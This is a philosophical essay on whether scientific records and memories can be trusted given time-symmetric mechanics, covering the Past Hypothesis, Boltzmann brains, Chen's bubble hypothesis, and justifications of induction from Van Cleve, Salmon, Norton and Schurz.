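Even someone who is sure of not being a Boltzmann brain has reason to worry that the scientific literature has gone wrong somewhere if it seems to support a theory that would make it worthless. Suppose I give a 2% credence to the literature being badly misleading. Suppose I also think that a misleading literature would have a 5% chance of pointing to a self-undermining theory, and a sound one only a 0.1% chance. If I then find that it does point to such a theory, my credence that it is misleading should rise to just over 50%. This sceptical argument doesn't use equal credence, so rejecting that principle doesn't answer it.

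The argument needn't make us distrust records in general. Astronomers have evidence about roughly the last 13 billion years, and the problem arises only when they extend the standard model to vastly longer times. Physicists already accept that quantum field theory, which works extremely well where they have tested it, breaks down at very short distances. They can likewise treat the cosmological model as accurate for the period they have evidence about but not for the extremely distant future. The catalogues of galaxies can then be right even if the Boltzmann brains that the model predicts never appear.

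Restricting the model to shorter times can't solve the reversibility problem, because the problem arises even for the state of an ice cube ten minutes ago. The doubtful step there is extending equal weighting from the future to the past.

Rejecting that extension removes a reason to distrust records without giving us a reason to trust them. Carroll keeps that trust by giving the threatening theories a negligible prior. Wallace does so by assuming that the records are probably reliable given what they contain, and Dogramaci and Schoenfield do so by starting with a high credence in being an ordinary observer. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that their records are reliable, and gives it up after hearing an argument from mechanics that the records are worthless. When they realize that the argument relies on mechanics learned from those same records, they should go back to 0.5, not up to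 0.99.

A crystal-ball gazer could defend the ball in the same way. If the ball showed laws of nature that implied crystal balls are useless, the gazer could object that our only evidence for those laws comes from the ball. The objection would be correct, but we would still have no reason to trust the ball.

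## What could justify believing that the past had low entropy?

A reader who has rejected every argument against trusting old notebooks may still want an argument for trusting them, and the Past Hypothesis would provide one. In *Time and Chance*, Albert imagines a row of glasses of warm water under a sort of pinball machine, with half-melted ice in some of the glasses. If we give equal weight to every arrangement of molecules that fits the glasses now, we reach the familiar false conclusion that the ice used to be more melted. If we instead suppose that all the ice was at the top of the machine ten minutes ago, and give equal weight to every arrangement that fits that earlier state, it is overwhelmingly likely that some glasses now contain partly melted ice. We still have to look to find out which ones.

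The Past Hypothesis would do the same for records by making it likely that things decay, that diaries have living authors, and that the word "rain" on a page came from a pen rather than a fluctuation. It would give the diary a likelihood ratio well above 1, though it wouldn't establish whether it rained on 3 March.

The early universe had low entropy because its hot gas was spread evenly. Evenly spread gas in a box has high entropy, but on a cosmic scale, gravity gives smooth matter lower entropy than clumped matter. When a thin cloud of dust collapses into a star, its particles speed up in all directions as they fall together, and far more arrangements become available to them. Chen's *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* cites Roger Penrose's estimate that a beginning as smooth as ours takes up about one part in 10^(10¹²³) of the possible states. Anyone who gives those states equal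 weight will therefore start with almost no credence in the Past Hypothesis.

### Evidence from the early universe

Wolpert and his co-authors prefer the second law to its rivals because of what cosmologists have learned about the Big Bang, though that evidence also comes to us through records. Albert points out that counting the arrangements compatible with the world's present state already takes every such record into account.

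Meacham argues in *The Meta-Reversibility Objection* that we can't treat the low-entropy beginning as evidence and not as something we infer. Conditionalization gives evidence a credence of 1 and never lowers it, but we would want to become less confident about the beginning if we discovered that astronomers' data were badly skewed, so the claim is a hypothesis. Chen adds that nobody would accept a description of the universe 14 billion years from now as evidence, and that if physics doesn't distinguish past from future, we should treat a description of it 14 billion years ago the same way. Chen's argument seems weaker to me because we remember yesterday and not tomorrow, although nobody remembers the Big Bang.

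### Finding the other boot

Albert concedes that we can't know about the low-entropy beginning the way we know everyday facts. *Atheistic Induction by Boltzmann Brains* (Monton 2018) quotes him as saying that our grounds are "more like our grounds for believing general theoretical laws". We believe the hypothesis because it helps us make successful predictions. For example, someone who digs up a boot can predict a fair chance of finding a matching one nearby. That prediction makes sense if the boots had an owner, but not if the first boot formed by chance.

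Monton objects that confirming a prediction takes time. When the second boot turns up, the digger must remember predicting it, and a Boltzmann brain could have the same memory without having predicted anything. This is a good objection if all our memories are in doubt, but not if we can trust our memory of an afternoon's digging.

According to Dogramaci, David Wallace has written that we should believe the Past Hypothesis because it explains a great deal of data, and Tim Maudlin has said that only lower entropy in the past can explain the stars we see. Dogramaci replies that if "explain" just means "make probable", then other hypotheses explain the data equally well. Chen has constructed one such hypothesis.

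### A fluctuation with matching boots

An ordinary fluctuation hypothesis predicts very little agreement among records. Chen points out that most fluctuations with about as much entropy as our surroundings would be a mess. One might contain a photograph of Barack Obama but no Obama, Napoleon's left shoe but not the right one, or books about pyramids but no pyramids. Our records fit together much better than that, which is overwhelming evidence against any hypothesis on which we live in a typical fluctuation with that much entropy.

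Chen therefore adds a condition. The hypothesis has three parts:

- The laws of mechanics are the usual time-symmetric ones.
- Every exact state of the universe is equally probable, with no special beginning.
- We are in a medium-sized fluctuation whose present state shows the same correlations as if it had developed from the Past Hypothesis's beginning.

The last part is a claim about where we are in the universe's history. Chen argues that defenders of the Past Hypothesis need a similar claim, even though adding one looks like cheating. If the universe lasts long enough after reaching equilibrium, fluctuations will produce many copies of us, so they must add that we live in the first epoch, before equilibrium.

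Under Chen's hypothesis, we live in a Boltzmann bubble. The Earth, the Milky Way and the people around us are real, but entropy is at its lowest now and was higher before. Five years ago I had more wrinkles than I do today, so the photograph of a five-year-old in my album doesn't resemble anyone in my past.

The coherence of our records can't count against the bubble hypothesis, because that hypothesis allows exactly the same present states as the Past Hypothesis, with the same probabilities. If three weather diaries agree, or a lake's sediment matches a tree's rings, the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. Chen thinks they are also about equally plausible beforehand, so we should give each a credence of about 0.5. Even if we were 60% sure that the laws don't allow such fluctuations, the bubble hypothesis would get a credence of up to 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

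The bubble seems to undermine itself, because the experiments that support mechanics would never have happened. To avoid this, Chen extends the bubble back 500 years, so that everything since the scientific revolution happened as recorded and only our beliefs about earlier times are false. This resembles the hypothesis that entropy was lowest in the year 1000. Accepting a 500-year bubble doesn't justify extending it to 14 billion years, because that would take a deeper fluctuation, and deeper fluctuations are much rarer. With 100 balls in two urns, the left urn holds 80 balls about 75,000 times as often as it holds 87, and about 5 × 10²⁰ times as often as it holds all 100. So if we live in a fluctuation, we should expect it to be the smallest one that leaves our evidence for the laws intact.

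In correspondence with Chen, Albert suggested that we can take the normal procedures of scientific inference as given, since science works well, and that this may require us to reject the bubble. Most scientists would probably respond the same way. But this response assumes that we can trust the inferences that the Past Hypothesis was supposed to justify.

### Simplicity, and a future in reverse

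Dogramaci's main argument begins from the point that if the evidence can't separate the two hypotheses, our priors have to. Bayesians use a prior to judge what evidence shows, so evidence alone can't tell them which prior to have. Someone who gives equal weight to every exact state will keep a low credence in the Past Hypothesis after seeing all our evidence. To show that this person started with the wrong prior, we need a reason that is at least partly a priori. Dogramaci thinks this reason has to be simplicity, by which he means any feature of a hypothesis, apart from how well it predicts the evidence, that could justify giving it a high prior.

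Suppose, unrealistically, that the Past Hypothesis made our evidence certain, but equal weighting still gave it a posterior of only 1%. The claim "our evidence is as it is, and the Past Hypothesis is false" also makes our evidence certain, so its prior must be 99 times that of the Past Hypothesis. Nobody would propose that claim as a scientific theory, so it seems reasonable to reject a prior that ranks it so far above the Past Hypothesis.

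Equal weighting is also suspect because it prevents us from learning from experience. If I think that every sequence of 100 coin tosses is equally probable, and the first 99 tosses land heads, my credence that the last one will land heads is still 0.5. Learning requires an uneven prior, but that doesn't support the Past Hypothesis in particular, because some uneven priors favour a fluctuation and still let us learn about the present and the future.

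Monton suggests a measure of simplicity taken from physics. In 2014, Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette defined a measure of complexity that is low at the beginning of the universe, high in the middle and low again at the end. Monton tentatively proposes that the universe is likely to have simple states at its boundaries, which would favour a low-entropy beginning. But the high-entropy end is also simple by this measure, so it gives us no reason to expect a low-entropy beginning rather than one in equilibrium.

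Dogramaci's own objection applies to any measure of simplicity. Let the *Future Hypothesis* be the mirror image of the Past Hypothesis, on which the universe will be in the same kind of low-entropy state 14 billion years from now as the Past Hypothesis puts it in 14 billion years ago. If the Past Hypothesis is simple, so is the Future Hypothesis. Because the laws are time-symmetric, the two also make the present entropy and the present correlations equally probable. We would then have to believe both, so entropy would be at its peak today and would fall from now on, with adults shrinking into children and omelettes turning back into eggs.

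The Future Hypothesis may seem unable to explain anything because we are used to explaining correlations by past causes. Dogramaci asks us to picture balls rolling slowly on a frictionless pool table, most of them on one side. We would naturally suppose that somebody racked them there and broke them with a weak shot, but they could also be on their way to assembling into a neat rack. Both explanations make the present positions likely, and if only that and simplicity matter, we have no reason to prefer the first.

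One might reply that we have seen ice melt, and the Past Hypothesis predicts melting better than the Future Hypothesis does. The urns show how much difference such evidence can make. Suppose the left urn has 80 balls now and we remember it having 83 ten steps ago. One hypothesis is that all 100 balls were on the left 51 steps ago, and another is that all 100 will be there 51 steps from now. Both give the same probability to finding 80 now, but the memory of 83 favours the first by more than 80 to 1.

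Dogramaci grants the point about melting ice but denies that it helps, because the Past Hypothesis and the Future Hypothesis aren't rivals. The choice is between the Past Hypothesis alone and the Past Hypothesis combined with the Future Hypothesis. Both options fit what we remember equally well, so we have to choose between them by their priors. Chen's bubble also predicts that ice melts while we watch it. Dogramaci argues that if the Past Hypothesis is better than the bubble, that can only be because it puts low entropy at more times. The combined hypothesis puts low entropy at still more times, so it should have an even higher prior.

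I doubt that a defender of simplicity has to accept this last step. A theory with a special beginning and no special end is shorter than a theory with both, and it predicts our evidence just as well. The bubble theory is arguably longer too, because to say which fluctuations count, Chen first has to describe what the Past Hypothesis would lead to and then add that this isn't what happened. Chen and Dogramaci reply that a theory can be simple in itself even if we refer to it indirectly, just as "the cause of the explosion" may be something simpler than the explosion. But we could describe the cause of an explosion in other ways, such as "a spark", and nobody seems to have found another way to describe the bubble.

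Still, a theory with only a special beginning is as short as one with only a special end, so simplicity favours neither. The memory of 83 balls, or of an ice cube that was bigger an hour ago, favours the special beginning. Simplicity may therefore justify trusting very old records, but only for someone who already trusts their memory of the recent past.

### Making it a law

Albert and Barry Loewer treat the Past Hypothesis as a law of nature and the probabilities of statistical mechanics as objective chances. Meacham explains why it matters whether the hypothesis is a law. If the laws permit any beginning and give equal chances to equal volumes of possible states, then believing in a low-entropy beginning means believing something that the theory makes extremely improbable. If the laws permit only a low-entropy beginning, they assign no chances to any other, and most of the permitted histories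 that lead to our present evidence agree with our records.

We still need a reason to believe in such a law, since we could equally imagine one that requires a high-entropy beginning. Meacham argues that this is a problem for anyone who thinks the probabilities express rational indifference. If indifference favours high-entropy beginnings because there are so many more of them, it should also favour laws that require them. For example, E. T. Jaynes gave larger probabilities to less informative descriptions, and "the universe began in a high-entropy state" is just as uninformative when we add "by law". Someone who thinks the probabilities are chances avoids this problem, because which law holds is not a matter of chance, so they can start with a high credence in the Past Hypothesis.

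Dogramaci objects that this freedom isn't a justification. If any coherent prior is acceptable, a flat-earther's prior is acceptable too. Meacham could answer that everyone who learns from experience has to favour some theories from the outset. That is true, but it doesn't give a reason to favour the theory that the past had low entropy.

It also isn't clear that the Past Hypothesis should count as a law. On one popular account, the laws are the axioms of the system that best combines simplicity with information about everything that ever happens. Chen, in a separate paper on the nature of laws, argues that people who hold this kind of view should treat the Past Hypothesis as a candidate for a fundamental law. Dorst (2023), in *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?*, argues that recent versions of the account make the hypothesis unnecessary. Even if Chen is right, laws of this kind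 summarize history. To know that the Past Hypothesis is one of them, we would already need to know a good deal about what happened, and we would have to learn that from records.

### "Not even false"

John Earman (2006) called the hypothesis "not even false", meaning that it isn't clear enough to be true or false. To say that the early universe had low entropy, we need a way to measure the volume of its possible states. Earman argued that there probably isn't a well-defined way to do this in general relativity, where space can change shape. He added that even if the universe as a whole began with low entropy, this wouldn't explain why a cup of coffee on a desk behaves as thermodynamics predicts. Winsberg (2004) had also argued, in *Can Conditioning on the "Past Hypothesis" Militate Against the Reversibility Objections?*, that Albert's proposal fails to account for our ordinary experience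 of thermodynamics.

One reply is that physicists can describe the early universe without putting a number on its entropy. Albert's formulation refers to whatever low-entropy state the normal procedures of cosmology eventually reveal. Wallace's (2024) Oxford talk, *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, set out to say what that state is likely to be, given what cosmologists have found so far. This answers the charge that the hypothesis has no content, though not the worry about the coffee. But we then have to consult telescopes and data files to find out what that content is, which makes the hypothesis an awkward foundation for trusting them.

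### Laws with a direction

Dogramaci sees three remaining options. One is to allow any coherent prior, which he rejects because it would allow the flat-earthers' priors too. Another is to extrapolate. We see ice melt, smoke spread and dunes erode, so we infer that the entropy of the whole universe is rising, and then that it has been rising for 14 billion years. Dogramaci finds this a weak basis for cosmology. Nobody can measure the universe's entropy, much of which is in black holes, and someone who relied only on appearances would also have to explain away flowers, anthills and the formation of planets.

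I think extrapolation deserves more credit than this. Newton extrapolated from falling bodies to the Moon, and a prior that favours steady trends over sudden reversals would count against both the bubble and the Future Hypothesis. As Dogramaci says, we would still have to defend that prior. Our evidence for the trend also depends on memories, such as those of ice cubes melting, and the reliability of memory is part of what we are trying to justify.

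Dogramaci thinks the least bad way out is to deny that the fundamental laws are time-symmetric. In 1986, GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a version of quantum mechanics in which each particle has a tiny chance, at every moment, of jumping into a much more definite position. Albert argues that these jumps could explain why entropy rises. The exact states that lead to falling entropy are scattered in minute clusters among the ordinary ones, so a random jump would almost certainly knock a system out of them. The same argument can't be run backwards to show that entropy was higher in the past, because the theory gives chances only for what will happen next.

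This would remove a reason to distrust records, but it wouldn't show that entropy was lower yesterday. To infer an earlier state from the present one, we would still need an assumption about how common each state was beforehand, as we did with the urns. Albert accepts this, and keeps the Past Hypothesis even on the collapse theory.

Dogramaci is also uncomfortable with reaching this conclusion through philosophy. Whether particles make such jumps is a question for experiment, and physicists are looking for the faint radiation that the jumps should produce. The evidence might strongly favour time-symmetric laws. It would be strange to tell the experimenters they must have made a mistake because otherwise we couldn't be sure there were dinosaurs.

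## Can circular support ever be legitimate?

Every argument for a low-entropy past relied at some point on records, or at least on memories of melting ice. In 1748 David Hume found the same kind of circularity in a simpler case. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect tomorrow's loaf to nourish them too. Logic doesn't guarantee that it will, and Hume asked what reasoning takes people from past loaves to the next one. In a passage reprinted in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), he wrote that there is an inference here "which wants to be explained". The obvious explanation is that such expectations have nearly always come true. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, calls this the naive reply, because past success is a reason to trust induction tomorrow only for someone who already uses the past to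 predict the future.

Bayesians usually answer that observations in line with a hypothesis raise its probability, but which hypotheses gain depends on the prior. Suppose that 40 of the last 50 inductive predictions came true. Someone who starts with no view about the success rate and uses Laplace's rule puts the chance of success next time at (40 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 0.79. Someone else thinks of nature as a drum of 100 tickets, 50 marked "right" and 50 marked "wrong", with each prediction using up one ticket. Only 10 of the remaining 50 tickets are marked "right", so they put the chance at 0.2. Both have conditionalized correctly on the same record. Eleven more successes would refute the ticket theory, but a version with a million tickets, half of them marked "right", would be consistent with half a million successes in a row. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*,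 argues more generally that for any finite body of evidence, some prior prevents learning from it.

### Using induction to defend induction

In 1984 Van Cleve argued that the naive reply can be perfectly good. The reply is that most of the inductive inferences people have drawn from true premises had true conclusions, so most such inferences, past and future, have true conclusions. This argument is circular because it uses induction to support induction, but it does not assume its conclusion as a premise.

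Van Cleve defends the inductive argument for induction by saying that a person can use a rule without first having a view about it. Skeels makes the same point about deduction in *A Tale of Two Nortons*: people who have never taken a logic class are still justified when they reason from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". So on a reliabilist view, if induction is in fact reliable, the argument can justify believing that it is.

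Wesley Salmon pointed out in 1957 that the opposite rule can be defended in exactly the same way. Two neighbours, Ines and Carl, have forecast the weather for a hundred days. Ines expects whatever has usually happened, and was right 90 times. Carl expects the reverse, and was right 10 times. Ines reasons that her rule has mostly worked, so it will keep working. Carl reasons that his rule has mostly failed and, because he expects the reverse of what has usually happened, that it will now start working. Ines can't object to Carl's last step without relying on her own rule.

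The two defences are not quite symmetrical. If the scores had been reversed, Ines would have concluded that induction was about to fail, and Carl would have concluded the same about counter-induction, so either rule could have counted against itself. But Ines would give up her rule after it had failed, while Carl would give up his after it had succeeded. This looks like a serious objection to Carl's rule, but it assumes that past failure is a bad sign, which Carl does not accept.

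Salmon's test shows that the argument can't persuade. Neither neighbour can convince the other, and a newcomer with no rule would have no reason to side with either. It doesn't follow that Ines and Carl are equally justified. On Van Cleve's view, that depends on whose rule is reliable, and at most one is, since the rules give opposite predictions. If the world is as regular as it seems, Ines's rule is the reliable one, so she is justified but Carl isn't.

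This doesn't help anyone who thinks that people must be able to tell by reflection whether they are justified, because Ines and Carl have reasons of the same form. Alston's complaint about the crystal ball also applies, since we wanted a way to find out which of the neighbours we resemble.

### Coherent, effective and predictive

Rovelli and Wolpert hold that a view becomes credible when its parts fit together and it keeps passing tests. The laws of mechanics, the low-entropy past, reliable records and the evolution of brains that can remember and reason all belong to one picture, and the brains that assembled it work by dissipation, as the picture requires. Rovelli and Wolpert think the circle between records and the second law does no harm while this picture "remains coherent, effective and predictive". They aren't trying to convert a sceptic. They allow that anything free of contradiction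 might be true, even that elves live among us or that each of us is a butterfly's dream, as the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi wondered. But no data could confirm or refute such ideas, so scientists set them aside unless something makes one of them likely.

Coherence among records gives them some support, even if that support is circular, because the records could have contradicted each other. Rovelli and Wolpert note that what we learn from mechanics experiments would contradict the records of lower entropy in the past if we fixed low entropy only at the present, but not if we fix it at the Big Bang.

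But Carl's outlook is coherent too, and by the theorem on circular reasoning, a person who doubts both the law and the records can be as consistent as one who trusts both. So the defence depends mainly on prediction. Rovelli and Wolpert say that no data could confirm or refute the hypothesis that entropy was lowest 500 years ago, and they prefer the Past Hypothesis because it agrees with so much cosmological data. But Chen's bubble fits those data equally well, so the preference has to come from the prior. Rovelli and Wolpert accept that all of science ultimately relies on priors, but then successful prediction doesn't justify preferring an entropy minimum 13 billion years ago to one 500 years ago.

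### Checking a forecast against a memory

Counting successes also requires trusting memory or written records. If a forecaster predicts on Monday that it will rain on Thursday, and it does, the forecaster can count this as a success only by remembering the forecast or looking it up in a notebook. Forecasters whose memories changed every forecast to match the weather would think they had a perfect record.

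In 1942 Roy Harrod proposed a way around this, which Hasan's *The Reliability of Memory* examines and tries to improve. Harrod noticed that people make some predictions and see them come true within the "specious present", the short stretch of time they experience as now. For example, someone who sees a flash of lightning expects it to end, and sees it end, in a single experience. They expect this because of what they seem to remember of earlier flashes. If memory were uninformative, such predictions would be no better than guesses, and almost anything could have happened instead. Their success is therefore evidence that memory is informative, and checking them doesn't require remembering them.

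Robert Coburn objected in 1960 that a false memory can lead to equally successful predictions. Suppose I seem to remember hearing a sound continuously for several minutes. I expect it to continue, and it does. Coburn's rival hypothesis is that the sound has been coming and going in ten-minute stretches for just over ten hours, and that the latest stretch began thirty seconds ago. If so, my memory is wrong, yet the sound is even more likely to continue, because Harrod assumed that the longer a pattern has lasted, the more likely it is to go on.

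Under a simple formula with this property, a pattern that has lasted for time T has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting a further time t. The chance of lasting one more second is therefore 300/301, or about 0.997, for five minutes of steady sound, and about 0.99997 for the longer pattern, which has lasted ten hours and thirty seconds. The successful prediction favours the false memory, but only by a factor of about 1.003, so even a slight prior preference for the simpler story would outweigh it.

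Successful predictions can't give Harrod this preference. They are strong evidence against random memories, but no evidence against false memories that lead us to expect the same next moment. Hasan argues that reliable memory is still the best explanation of our having the experiences that memory leads us to expect, and that this version escapes Coburn's objection. Even if it does, a second or two of confirmed expectation is very little support for trusting two centuries of thermodynamics notebooks. Laurence BonJour has also pointed out that a person needs memory to follow any complicated argument, and Harrod's takes too long to think through without it.

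### Norton's arch

In all these defences, everything else rests on one argument or one kind of evidence. Norton thinks this is the mistake. On his "material theory" of induction, particular facts, not general rules, make inductive inferences good. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all do, but it would be foolish to infer that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is good because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. No similar fact holds for wax.

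People learned that fact about elements by other inductions, which relied on other facts. If each of these facts had to be more general than the last, the regress would never end. Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that mature sciences contain no such hierarchy. For example, astronomers use the inverse-square law of gravity to justify fitting an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus, and the elliptical orbits of the planets are in turn evidence for the law.

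Norton compares circular support to an arch rather than a tower, where each layer of stones rests on the one below. The two sides of an arch hold each other up, and neither could stand alone, so masons rest the stones on a temporary wooden frame, called centring, until the last one is in place. Scientists use hypotheses in the same way, reasoning from something they haven't yet established, with an obligation to find independent support for it later. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition worked out the distances to the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed as closely as possible, but they never found independent support for that assumption. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets circle the Sun also gave distances, and it later gained support from Newton's mechanics.

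On this account, circularity is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or fails to determine an answer. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, gives the yin-yang symbol as a harmless case. The black area equals the white area, and the white area is whatever the black leaves over. Each depends on the other, but if the whole symbol has an area of 1, both must be one half.

John Dalton's atomic theory contained a circle that left both the formula for water and the weight of an oxygen atom undetermined. Dalton needed the formula to find the weight, and he needed the weight to find the formula. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, so an oxygen atom weighs about 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if water is HO, 16 times as much if it is H₂O, and 4 times as much if it is HO₂. Dalton chose HO, and chemists took over half a century to gather the evidence that established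 H₂O.

The second law and our records seem to be in Dalton's position. The theorem on circular reasoning makes their probabilities nearly equal but doesn't fix the value. Some other fact has to do that, and no such fact seems able to rule out Chen's bubble. Norton allows two responses when a gap like this can't be closed. Scientists may decide that there was no fact to discover and adopt a convention, or they may accept that the evidence is lost, as it is for many details of ancient civilizations. Nobody would want to settle by convention whether there were dinosaurs, so we would have to accept that we don't know, which is an odd conclusion about one of the best-supported claims in science.

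Julien Tricard objected in a review that a proposition can give support only if it already has some, and that no proposition in a circle has support before the others do. Norton replied that science is full of propositions that support each other, and that if a general theory of dependence forbids this, the theory needs revising. His reply shows that scientists accept such circles, but Tricard could agree and still ask what entitles scientists to accept them. Centring may be a better answer, because a hypothesis that begins with a modest credence of its own, as C. I. Lewis required of memories, can support other propositions before they support it.

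Skeels criticizes earlier versions of the theory with a dilemma. If facts justify inductive inferences whether or not anybody knows them, then believers in general rules can likewise claim that the mere fact of nature's uniformity justifies induction. If people have to know the facts, Norton says that this knowledge comes from a web of beliefs that support each other inductively, but then the inferences holding the web together need justifying too. Skeels grants that beliefs may support each other in a circle, but denies that this helps with rules of inference, because a rule has no content that could fit or clash with a belief. Norton holds that Hume's problem can't be stated without universal rules. That may be so, but Carl could still ask why anyone should expect the next sample of bismuth to behave like the others, and the answer would rely on earlier samples.

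Raphael Scholl asked for more assurance that the circles of support in a mature science are benign. Norton answered in 2026 that nobody could check a whole science alone, but that scientists do it collectively. Each has a strong incentive to look for unsupported claims, he argued, because finding one might make them their field's next Einstein. If a science has stayed stable for a long time under this scrutiny, it probably contains no such claims. Its stability is good evidence against mistakes that somebody could find. But we know about that stability from historical records, so the argument can't answer a doubt about all records at once.

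### The best method available, reliable or not

Schurz tries to justify induction by proving that no available method does better. He does not try to prove that induction is reliable, because in a chaotic world no method would be. Hans Reichenbach tried a similar approach in the 1930s and 1940s, but a real clairvoyant would beat ordinary induction, and nobody can rule out clairvoyants in advance. Schurz therefore applies induction to the methods themselves, so if a clairvoyant turns out to have the best record, we should follow the clairvoyant.

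The proof concerns a forecasting game. In each round, *m* methods each predict an event by naming a number between 0 and 1. The event then happens, and each method scores up to 1 point depending on how close it was. Schurz's "meta-inductivist" predicts a weighted average of what the methods predict, and the weight of a method with a total score S after *n* rounds is proportional to:

e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1))

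Suppose Ines has scored 90 over a hundred days and an almanac has scored 80. With two methods, η is about 0.234, so Ines's weight is e^(0.234 × 10), or about 10.4, times the almanac's. If she predicts rain tomorrow (1) and the almanac predicts a dry day (0), the weighted prediction is 0.91. If Carl, who scored 10, replaced the almanac, his share of the total weight would be about 1 in 140 million.

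Schurz shows, using results from machine learning, that for any sequence of events and any finite set of methods:

best method's average score − meta-inductivist's average score ≤ 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*)

With ten methods, the meta-inductivist is at most 0.27 points per round behind the best after 100 rounds, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.027 after 10,000. The scoring must be convex, meaning that the penalty for an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. The theorem assumes nothing about the regularity of the world, and it holds even if some of the methods are designed to mislead the meta-inductivist. Copying whichever method is currently ahead gives no such guarantee.

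This does better than the naive reply, because Carl can accept a mathematical proof without first accepting induction. Schurz adds that scientific induction has the best record so far, so meta-induction recommends it. Henderson (2023) finds no convincing argument that the justification carries over from meta-induction to ordinary induction. Sterkenburg objected in a later paper that even if it did, it would cover only the next round. Schurz replies that some inductive methods, such as Laplace's rule, treat distant events just as they treat the next one, so recommending such a method now covers both. But Schurz concedes that predictive success alone can't justify a law meant to hold forever, and physicists usually state the second law without a time limit.

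A more direct problem is that the meta-inductivist in Schurz's proof keeps track of every score infallibly, as Pitts (2023) points out in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*. Suppose Ines's scores and the almanac's are swapped in the notebook. The weighted prediction of rain is then 0.09, and the theorem no longer protects the person using the notebook. Real scores are also open to dispute. Billions of people belong to religions that credit prophets with true predictions, and the Stoics cited a good track record in defense of both divination and science. A historian could reject reports of miracles on the ground that nature is uniform, but would then be using induction to compile the scores that are supposed to justify induction.

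Claims about the distant past can't enter the game. A forecast of rain on Thursday can be scored by whether it rains that day. But if a geologist and a believer in Chen's bubble disagree about what happened a million years ago, they can't wait and observe the event. They can only compare their claims with records, and they disagree about whether to trust those records.

### Telling a good circle from a bad one

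Some of the proposed conditions concern the believer or the rule rather than the circle itself. Bergmann's is about whether the believer has doubts, and Van Cleve's is about whether the rule is in fact reliable. Either may affect whether a person is justified, but someone deciding which circles to trust can't apply Van Cleve's condition, and anyone confident enough would meet Bergmann's.

Two others are easier to use. The first comes from Glymour's work on testing, and requires that different observations could have broken the circle. Roxanne's gauge fails this, but it can't be enough, because Carl passes. If counter-induction had kept succeeding, he would have had to give it up. The second combines Salmon's test with Norton's point about open answers, and requires that the evidence not support a rival circle equally well. Here is how four circles do:

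| Circle | Could observations have broken it? | Does the evidence exclude rival circles? |
|---|---|---|
| Roxanne's gauge, checked by its own readings | No | No |
| Induction, defended by its past success | Yes | No, counter-induction has the same defence |
| Radiocarbon dates and historical dates | Yes, and early results did | Yes, if records in general are sound |
| The second law and records of the past | Yes | Only rivals that predict different records |

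The last two rows differ less than they seem. Chen's bubble hypothesis would discredit the historical dates of Egyptian tombs as thoroughly as the low-entropy past, since it implies that nobody built the tombs. Anyone who requires a circularly supported hypothesis to beat every conceivable rival therefore has to reject radiocarbon dating along with the second law. One can accept both if the hypothesis has to beat only rivals that make different predictions, but one still needs a reason to give the other rivals a low prior.
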